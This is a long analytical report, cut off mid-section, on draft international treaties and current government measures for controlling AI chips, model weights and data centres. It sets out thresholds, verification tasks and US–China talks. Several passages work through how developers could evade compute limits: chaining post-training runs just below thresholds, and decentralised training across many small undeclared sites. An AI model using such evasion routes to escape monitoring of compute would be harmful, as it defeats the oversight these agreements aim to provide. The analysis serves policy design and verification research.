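# Gaps in international agreements controlling AI chips, model weights and data centres

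## Chips, weights and data centres, and the drafts that would control them

Under proposed international agreements on AI hardware, states would limit dangerous AI development by controlling specialised processors, the data centres that house them, and the files that hold finished models. Researchers and campaign groups have published several drafts since 2023, but no state has signed one. Most of the tools in the drafts, such as declarations, inspections and export bans, come from nuclear and chemical arms control treaties. Like those treaties, the drafts leave some equipment, sites and periods uncovered, and compliance with some of their duties is hard or impossible to check.

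### Chips, weights and units of compute

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. Such chips are usually compared with the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia designed for data centres. The H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to the May 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose draft is the most detailed so far. A data centre houses many such chips in one building, with the network that connects them, a power supply and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that ten thousand H100s draw about ten megawatts continuously. Owners often rent their chips out over the internet, so the customer may be in one country and the chips in another.

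A trained model is a set of files containing numbers called weights, and training is the process of setting them. The developer starts with random weights, feeds the model large amounts of data, and uses a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Developers call this first stage pre-training. Post-training then changes the weights again to adapt the model to particular uses. Inference means running the finished model on chips to answer questions, which leaves the weights unchanged.

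A treaty could treat training and inference differently because they look different from outside. Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging intermediate results, which takes fast connections. Inference can use much slower ones, so inspectors could in principle allow inference but block training by fitting slow cables. However, this difference is shrinking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites work at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training a hundredfold, with comparable results.

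Model weights pose a separate problem because they are files, which anyone can copy. A laboratory may take months to train a model, but whoever obtains the weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it.

Two units come up in every draft, and they are easy to confuse. FLOP counts arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the total measures the size of a training run. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed of a chip or a group of chips. An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed: Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is the MIRI draft itself, set it at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The two units connect as follows:

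training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × speed per chip (FLOP/s) × share of that speed achieved × seconds

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed would take about 320 years to do that many operations. Ten thousand would take twelve days, or a little over three weeks at half speed, which is closer to what developers get in practice.

This arithmetic explains why the MIRI draft limits both FLOP and chips. The main limit is on training and is set in FLOP, which nobody can measure from outside a building. The draft also limits how many unmonitored chips anyone may gather in one place, because inspectors can count chips. With so few unmonitored chips, a forbidden training run there would take years.

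### Why drafters start from hardware

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a treaty that limits what models can do, but they reject this approach because nobody can predict a model's abilities with confidence before it is trained. Tests on a finished model come too late to prevent it from being made. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers the testers didn't think of. Drafters therefore regulate compute instead, the processing power used to train or run a model, because more of it has tended to produce more capable models.

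Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) write in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that compute is attractive to regulators because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase they take from earlier work. Large data centres occupy land and draw power, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and chips can be counted and have known speeds. Chips are also expensive. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so a rule that starts at that size would affect few private individuals.

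Few firms make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced logic, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the high-bandwidth memory. An analysis in Lawfare describes this concentration as unusual, and finds that the companies that provide computing to others are also concentrated, but less so. Concentrated chip production would make monitoring easier for a treaty body, because almost every new AI chip passes through a small number of sites.

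Algorithms have none of these properties. A better training method is an idea that can travel in a paper or a conversation, costs nothing to reproduce, and requires no factory that could be inspected. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. The pace may well be faster now. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. At threefold a year, a task that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 120 in four years. A hardware limit therefore becomes less effective unless it is repeatedly lowered, which is why drafters provide for regular revision and why MIRI would also restrict some research.

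A second weakness in the case for hardware controls is that concentrated manufacturing helps control chips that haven't been made yet, but does little about the 20 million or so frontier AI chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues also concede that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

### The main drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written at the AI company Conjecture, is the earliest of the relevant drafts. Parties would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, for civilian or military purposes, of any AI system above a "moratorium threshold" of training compute. Developers of systems in a band below that threshold would have to show that they followed safety rules. The Parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Miotti left the enforcement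 agency to later negotiations.

Miotti later co-wrote a much larger plan, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), which aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for 20 years. Two further phases would follow, one to build international institutions that can survive rivalry between states and one to develop the science of AI under human control. The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than the one in his own *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). On his reading, a single international body would carry out all frontier development under *A Narrow Path*.

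Aguirre would instead use graduated rules: mandatory compute accounting, compute caps, legal liability for developers, and safety standards that tighten with risk. The caps are unusual because they cover running a model as well as training it. The Keep the Future Human website sketches how hardware might enforce them. A chip would perform a licensed amount of training or inference and then need new permission to continue, so withholding permission would shut the model down.

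Most of these drafts use size as the trigger for a ban, but the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 uses it to trigger audits. A developer who crosses the compute threshold must submit to audits of the model, its security and the company's governance. National AI safety institutes (the state bodies that test advanced models) would judge the model, and if they found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Unlike several earlier proposals, the treaty does not exempt a joint international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues want it to cover military models and think it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

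Al Ramiah and colleagues go back to a fixed ceiling on training and put much of the burden on the chip. Their "Pause Button", first posted in June 2025, combines three sets of measures:

- technical ones, such as chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit, or that run only until a licence expires;
- tracing, through a registry of chips and identity checks on people who rent computing;
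- regulation, mainly export controls and limits on chip production.

They acknowledge that the most tamper-resistant version of the technical part does not exist yet, and that a developer could evade a cap on individual devices by splitting one large training run into many small ones.

MIRI's draft, from November 2025, is the only one here that both reads as a complete treaty and includes commentary on each clause. Its central rule bans training above a set size and requires approval for smaller runs above a lower limit. Parties would move every covered cluster (a group of AI chips above a set size) into declared and monitored data centres, open their chip factories to monitoring, accept continuous checks on how the chips are used, and restrict research that would make the limits easier to evade. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus and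 oversee a technical body. As a last resort, states could take limited military action against a site that was developing superintelligence. The May 2026 summary keeps all fifteen articles and the same thresholds, and the full text appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, so the 2025 wording is still the version to read.

The drafts differ in how far they control inference, and this difference has become more important since they were published. Scher and colleagues focus on training and leave inference largely free, but they write that a model able to automate much of AI development would call for controls on both. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. That premise no longer holds, because AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. By their reasoning, an agreement signed today would also have to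 control inference, and they expected those controls to be more invasive.

### Four kinds of control gap

An agreement has a control gap when it sets no duty for an item, place, act or period it needs to govern, or provides no way to check compliance. Gaps come in four kinds, and the drafts contain examples of each.

The MIRI draft allows groups of chips too small to count as a covered cluster to stay outside declared data centres. This exemption is deliberate, both to spare hobbyists and because small groups are hard to find. It still leaves a gap if enough small groups can together do what a large group is forbidden to do.

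An agreement would most obviously leave out states that have not joined. It could also leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but whose disputed status makes ordinary membership awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Without a similar arrangement, the agreement would not cover the most important chip factories.

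MIRI's draft agreement gives Parties 120 days from entry into force to locate their covered clusters, move them into declared data centres and file a register. Until a register exists, inspectors have no list to check for missing chips, so a state that wanted to hide some would do it then.

Under the 2023 treaty, Parties must report the amount and location of their own large concentrations of hardware. They recognise that outside investigators will need access, but promise only to negotiate about it. Without that access, a state could file a false report, and the breach would come to light only through a leak or another state's intelligence service.

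### Three tasks, and which of them the drafts neglect

In their July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten offer a way to sort the practical measures in all these texts. Koopmanschap co-wrote the Pause Button and Barten co-wrote the conditional treaty, both of which the study assesses. They start from the principle that wherever someone has enough computing capacity to break an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They divide the work into preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. This division follows one in the MIRI draft.

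They then marked which policies each of eight proposals contains. Four are substantive plans with their own thresholds: the MIRI draft, the Pause Button, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's. The other four are studies of verification methods. The table totals these marks, and each "possible" figure is the number of policies on the list times the number of proposals.

| Task | Policies on the list | Marks in all eight proposals | Marks in the four plans |
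|---|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips from violating the rules | 15 | 56 of 120 possible | 27 of 60 possible |
| Bring new chips under monitoring | 11 | 34 of 88 possible | 18 of 44 possible |
| Find hidden chips | 8 | 30 of 64 possible | 9 of 32 possible |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that proposals pay most attention to chips already under monitoring, and less to new and hidden ones. The raw totals support this, but they depend on how finely the policies are divided. For instance, Koopmanschap and Barten count visible-light and infrared satellite images as one policy, and counting them separately would have lengthened the list for hidden chips. As a share of the possible total across the eight proposals, hidden and monitored chips both score 47 per cent.

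The four plans alone support the finding better. In them, the share for hidden chips drops to 28 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for monitored chips and 41 per cent for new ones. Aguirre's proposal and the Pause Button have no marks under hidden chips. Most of the work on how to find hidden chips is in the technical studies, and much of it is not yet in the plans that states might one day sign.

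If governments fail to find hidden chips, they have no crude remedy, because nobody can switch off a data centre they do not know about. By contrast, if inspectors cannot tell what a declared data centre is doing, they can have its power cut, and if new chips start to go missing, governments can halt production at a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as algorithms improve, because smaller sites will be enough for a violation and are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. They call the size at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

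The tasks depend on one another. If every new chip went straight into a monitored building, the search for hidden chips would be needed only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten do not recommend that researchers work only on detection, where progress may be harder than on the other two tasks.

Their analysis covers technical feasibility, and they list its omissions. They do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles, any of which might defeat a measure before its technical limits do. They assume that each state carries out its part, so they do not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. They do not discuss what should happen after someone detects a violation, or what would deter the violator. They also exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

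Model weights are also missing, though the paper does not list them among its omissions. None of the 34 policies in its tables covers custody of the weights. The Pause Button does include such a policy, "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an outside body holds the key. The three tasks track chips from the factory to the data centre, so someone could copy the weights out of a perfectly monitored building and run them on a group of chips too small for anyone to have declared.

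## What governments have agreed so far

No agreement that governments had announced by December 2026 limits how many AI chips a state may hold or how large a model its companies may train. Most are political declarations, which create no obligations in international law. The rules that restrict chips are national, mainly American export controls, and they bind companies. The table lists the main instruments by date, with national rules and bilateral deals last.

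| Instrument | Binding? | Names chips, weights or data centres? | May anyone inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | No | Chips and data centres; AI models, but not their weights | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No treaty text | None | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | No; voluntary for six companies | None reported | Auditors hired by the companies |
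| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026) | No | None reported | Outside experts may test models |
| UN Secretary-General's call (November 2026) | No; a proposal | No text yet | Proposes independent oversight |
| US export controls | Yes, under US law | Chips | No international inspection |
| US deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Government assurances, at least from Saudi Arabia | Chips | None reported |

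### The United States and China

The current round of AI talks between the United States and China began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). On the weekend before the next summit, in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

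US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI discussions between the United States and China, according to Khaama Press. This excludes most of what the treaty drafts cover. It is a particular problem for the MIRI draft because its Executive Council would at first consist of these two states.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes in full the White House fact sheet's three-sentence passage on AI. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, planned the next exchange for no later than November, and agreed to create a communication channel for SI incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not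 the superintelligence that *A Narrow Path* would prohibit.

The announcement gave no opening date for the channel. It also left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Even a working channel would help only after something had gone wrong and one government had chosen to report it. It would not expose a state secretly building a forbidden cluster, because there would be no incident to report.

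Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, with a lead of at least a year, he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most of the verification methods in the drafts would require the United States to open up, because foreign inspectors would have to see inside its data centres.

Presidents Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Chips had been among the most closely watched issues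 before the meeting, but neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official summary mentioned them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. No text has been published, so it is unclear whether the guardrails would apply to hardware, to models or only to how governments use them.

### Pledges by companies and calls for a framework

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026, is a domestic arrangement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

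- technical controls, under which a company monitors its models in training and in use, and makes sure they don't break into outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

The six companies in the accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) choose their own auditors, and the accord prescribes no common method of testing. They are to meet regularly to work out standards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House set deadlines of 31 December for internal teams and outside auditors, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

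The accord's reported controls cover how models behave, not who buys chips, even though Nvidia signed it. A company's audit reports go to its own board, so even full compliance would give other governments nothing to check. The board also decides how to respond to a bad audit, whereas the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would oblige the state to step in.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a small international membership. Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants on 9 November, including the US Treasury secretary and leaders from Japan and the United Kingdom, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as government signatories,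 along with ten companies. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also includes Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They would publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository and warn each other early about serious incidents. Developers agree to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and intend to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

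Little of this would help control chips or weights. Evaluation comes only after training. A shutdown mechanism lets a developer stop its own service, but not copies of the weights that someone else is running elsewhere. The Netherlands signed, but none of the reported commitments covers ASML's lithography machines. The whistleblower channels may be the most useful part, because a technician at a secret data centre could know about it long before any satellite analyst did. But the channels are meant for reports of "systemic risks", and it isn't clear that hidden hardware would count.

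Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he didn't object to anything in the statement. But he said voluntary commitments have not worked before and will not work now without regulators to follow them up.

On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework would be backed by independent oversight, which the other international texts lack. However, Guterres cannot compel countries to act, and the United States is hostile to global governance of AI. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, spoke of rejecting it in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to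 the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration has since agreed to talk with China directly, so it may object more to worldwide institutions than to international agreements in general. A UN framework without the United States would leave out the country whose companies design most AI chips.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The US State Department announced it in December 2025 with eleven signatory states, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Its founding text is the only one of these multi-country declarations known to name both chips and data centres.

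The *Pax Silica Declaration* requires little of its signatories. They "encourage" partnerships on compute, semiconductors and "frontier foundation models", "seek" to build trusted networks that include data centres, and "intend" to strengthen cooperation on security. The declaration contains no numbers, reporting duties or inspection body. It comes closest to a control where the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each state to keep its own rules and enforce them as it likes.

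The coalition's purpose is also nearly the opposite of a treaty to limit AI, because members promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this a reversal of earlier American policy and notes that it comes with no licensing requirements. If the coalition succeeds, more countries will have large data centres, and enforcing a later agreement would mean finding and monitoring more sites.

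Pax Silica's membership could still be useful to treaty drafters. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed twenty states and the European Union as members in June 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The Atlantic Council had described the Netherlands in April as a partner that chose not to sign, and Taiwan was also a non-signatory partner at that time. So the coalition already includes most of the countries outside China whose factories a chip agreement would have to monitor, but it doesn't require any member to open its factories to inspectors.

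The United States has found it hard to use a declaration that imposes no duties, even for its own ends. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and then joined China's rival AI framework. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, American officials responded by drafting a letter telling the 35 countries that had signed a looser statement on AI opportunity that they had to choose. Reuters saw the draft in August but could not establish when the United States would send it. The rival group is sizeable, with China forming AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July (Asia Times, 2026).

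### US export controls and bilateral deals

In practice, access to advanced AI chips depends on whether the US government allows their sale. An export control requires a company to obtain a licence before it ships a listed item to a listed destination. The present system grew out of a 2018 law and the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which the Biden administration coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2025, that administration added the AI Diffusion Framework, which divided countries into three licensing tiers. The Atlantic Council notes that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all in the second tier, objected to being kept at least a generation behind. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025.

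American export rules for AI chips now depend on the destination, because Washington did not replace the framework with another worldwide scheme. The rules bar Russia from obtaining the chips. They also barred China until December 2025, when Washington agreed to let it buy Nvidia's second most advanced chips, but security conditions were still delaying shipments in March 2026.

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Singapore is on the list even though it is a member of Pax Silica, which suggests that the coalition's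 promise of access carries little legal weight.

A draft rule of March 2026 would have come much closer to the treaty proposals. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* carries an account by Reuters, which had seen the document. Its requirements grew with the size of the installation:

- Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To be exempt, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevents them from being linked into a cluster.
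- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the US government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits by American export control officials.
- For 200,000 or more, the foreign state might have to invest in AI data centres in the United States or give security guarantees.

The software condition on the smallest installations matters because a thousand H100s, linked together and running at half speed, could do the 10²⁵ operations of a GPT-4-sized training run in about eight months. A hundred thousand could do it in under three days. The draft would have let buyers acquire useful computing capacity without close inspection only if the chips could not easily work together. Preventing that would have depended on software in the buyer's possession and on monitoring by the seller, who has an interest in further sales. The draft also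 left out model weights, which the Biden framework had restricted.

Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could reduce the diversion of chips to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought it was too broad, and said that applying it to allies everywhere raised the suspicion that Washington wanted bargaining power more than security. The investment condition supports that suspicion, because investment in data centres in the United States provides no information about what happens to chips abroad.

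The Commerce Department confirmed in March that it was discussing new rules but did not commit to the draft. The draft appears never to have taken effect. The November rule added Singapore and Brazil by name, and there would have been little reason to do so if a worldwide licence requirement already covered them. Reports of the November rule also do not mention size tiers or site visits.

Instead, the department pointed to its deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE as the model. Both countries agreed to invest in the United States, and Washington required government assurances from Saudi Arabia before the kingdom could buy advanced chips. The United States and the UAE also have a standing working group, which first met in March 2026 and includes officials from the US Departments of Commerce, Energy and War, according to UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*.

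US chip export deals can impose conditions on a buyer that no declaration has imposed, because the United States can withhold the next shipment. But while the buyer makes promises about the chips it imports, the United States accepts no limit on the chips it keeps, and a third country has no right to check either of them. China, which would have to be part of any agreement to stop dangerous AI development, is the target of the export rules and has no say in them.

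A government can also change these rules alone whenever its priorities change. Trump told Fox News in November that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best available. American media reported that he had delayed tougher limits. When reporters asked him about the split in his administration, he said it was unwise to insult China just before a visit. China treats its own exports the same way. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the new chip rule, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports.

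## Which chips, training runs and places the drafts cover

No government has agreed to limit training, so only the limits in the drafts can be compared. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in the four plans that set them. The largest training run allowed under *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan is a thousand times bigger than the largest allowed under the MIRI draft.

| Plan | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
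|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² | No limit | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Pause Button | 10²⁵ | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000) |

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped very few training runs so far. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about that much pre-training compute if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, but the company used less than it had for the previous model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the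 frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used. Those models would have been legal under the two highest bans, although some may have needed a licence. MIRI's ban, by contrast, is set below the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A run at MIRI's limit would cost around a million dollars.

High limits on training compute are easier to enforce. A 10²⁷ FLOP training run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, according to an estimate quoted in Transformer, and that many would be hard to hide. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges this advantage but gives it little weight, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs and a limit set too high can't be corrected afterwards.

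How long a developer could train a model before needing a licence depends on the limits on both computing speed and total training compute. Aguirre's plan would let a developer hold chips with a combined speed of just under 10¹⁸ FLOP/s without a licence. Running at half speed, those chips would take less than eight months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the point at which training needs a licence. Under *A Narrow Path*, it would take more than six years.

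The drafts also count different operations. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Because the definition has no conversion rate, a lawyer could argue that an 8-bit run contains hardly any FLOP. The MIRI draft avoids this by using the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw total.

### MIRI's three limits on training

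*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets three limits:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a state must report the run before it starts and give the treaty's technical body the code, access to the data and an estimate of the total. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause.
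- Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training is banned.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is banned.

The limit on post-training is aimed at models that already exist. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. No treaty can recall those files, so Scher and colleagues' draft lets people keep running the models but restricts how much anyone may change them. Any further training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training. If a developer exceeds a limit without authorisation, the draft treats this as a presumed attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove intent.

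The limits apply to each run, and neither the definitions nor the article on training specifies whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. A developer could give an old model 9 × 10²² FLOP of post-training, declare the run finished, and start another. The obvious fix is to count all the operations that have gone into a model, including those used to train any earlier model it was built from. MIRI concedes that counting FLOP still needs more precise rules.

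### What counts as a cluster

The 2023 treaty has states report "large concentrations" of hardware but sets no numerical threshold. In the MIRI draft, a covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to do work together. Two servers with eight H100s each are not a covered cluster, but adding a third in the same building makes all three one. A single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips is also a covered cluster.

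Sixteen is meant to be few enough that a forbidden run would take too long. Working with 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them at half that speed manage:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that rate, the chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues accept that people could do the smaller run on undeclared chips, but think two years is impractical enough to deter the larger one.

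By the same arithmetic, 10²³ FLOP would take 73 days, so an owner could carry out banned post-training in that time on chips that the draft lets them keep without telling anyone. Sixteen H100s don't have enough memory to retrain the largest open models in full, but smaller models would fit.

### Many small sites working together

The two-year figure applies only if the sixteen chips work alone. Developers have been learning to train one model in many places at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this: a large company may split a run between its own distant data centres, or a community may pool its chips over the internet. The second is the one small unmonitored sites could copy.

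According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over typical home connections would take 5,000 years if chips exchanged results after every batch of data, as they do inside one building. A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces this traffic by having each site train its own complete copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the accumulated changes. The sites can reduce it further by rounding those changes to fewer digits.

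These methods waste some of the compute. With eight sites, a run does about as well as a central run with two-thirds of the compute. Epoch AI naively extrapolates this to 10,000 sites and gets a sixfold loss. The table applies the same curve to sites with 16 H100s each, at 2025 prices. It leaves out breakdowns and the time spent sending updates, so the real times would be longer.

| Sites | Cost of chips | Extra compute needed | Time to match a central 10²⁴ run | Time to match a central 10²⁶ run |
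|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | None | 2 years | 200 years |
| 8 | $4 million | 1.5 times | 4.5 months | 38 years |
| 100 | $50 million | 2.5 times | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | $500 million | 3.8 times | 3 days | 9 months |
| 10,000 | $5 billion | 6 times | Under a day | 6 weeks |

Existing decentralised training networks are already close to MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest pre-training runs on such networks that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and their size had been growing about twentyfold a year. The biggest active network, Templar, was sustaining 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days. Epoch AI doesn't expect these networks to catch up with the leading companies this decade, because they will struggle to gather enough chips. That forecast is reassuring for a treaty with a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, but much less so for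 one at 10²⁴.

The MIRI draft forbids this kind of training. It treats chips networked to work together as one cluster, however slow the connection, and bars owners from moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring. But each site looks legal by itself. As MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out, someone could collect thousands of GPUs in small groups and, if inspectors found one group, deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

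In response, MIRI announced in April 2026 that it was adding a memory limit to the definition. A cluster is now also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in sixteen H100s. The H200, for example, is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an owner could keep only nine undeclared instead of sixteen. With less memory at each site, a developer would have to train a smaller model or split a large one across more sites. In MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

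MIRI's claim that this closes the loophole seems too strong, because doubling the price wouldn't necessarily deter a state. MIRI also relies on whistleblowers, since tens of thousands of sites would need technicians and one of them would probably talk. This argument is persuasive for a frontier-scale run but weaker for a run at the draft's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which eight sites could match in four and a half months on the figures above. Even if the memory rule multiplied the number of sites by five in this case as well, a small and loyal team could look after all forty.

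Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* is more optimistic because so few companies own most AI chips that a government could follow their purchases even if they spread the chips over many buildings, and because cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends chip tracking and forensic accounting as well as limits on memory and compute. Tracking chips and money could work even where inspectors can't recognise a small site from outside, but it would be less effective for chips that changed owners before anyone kept records.

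### How a fixed limit weakens

As algorithms improve, a fixed limit permits more capable models every year:

equivalent compute today = limit × (yearly gain in efficiency)^years

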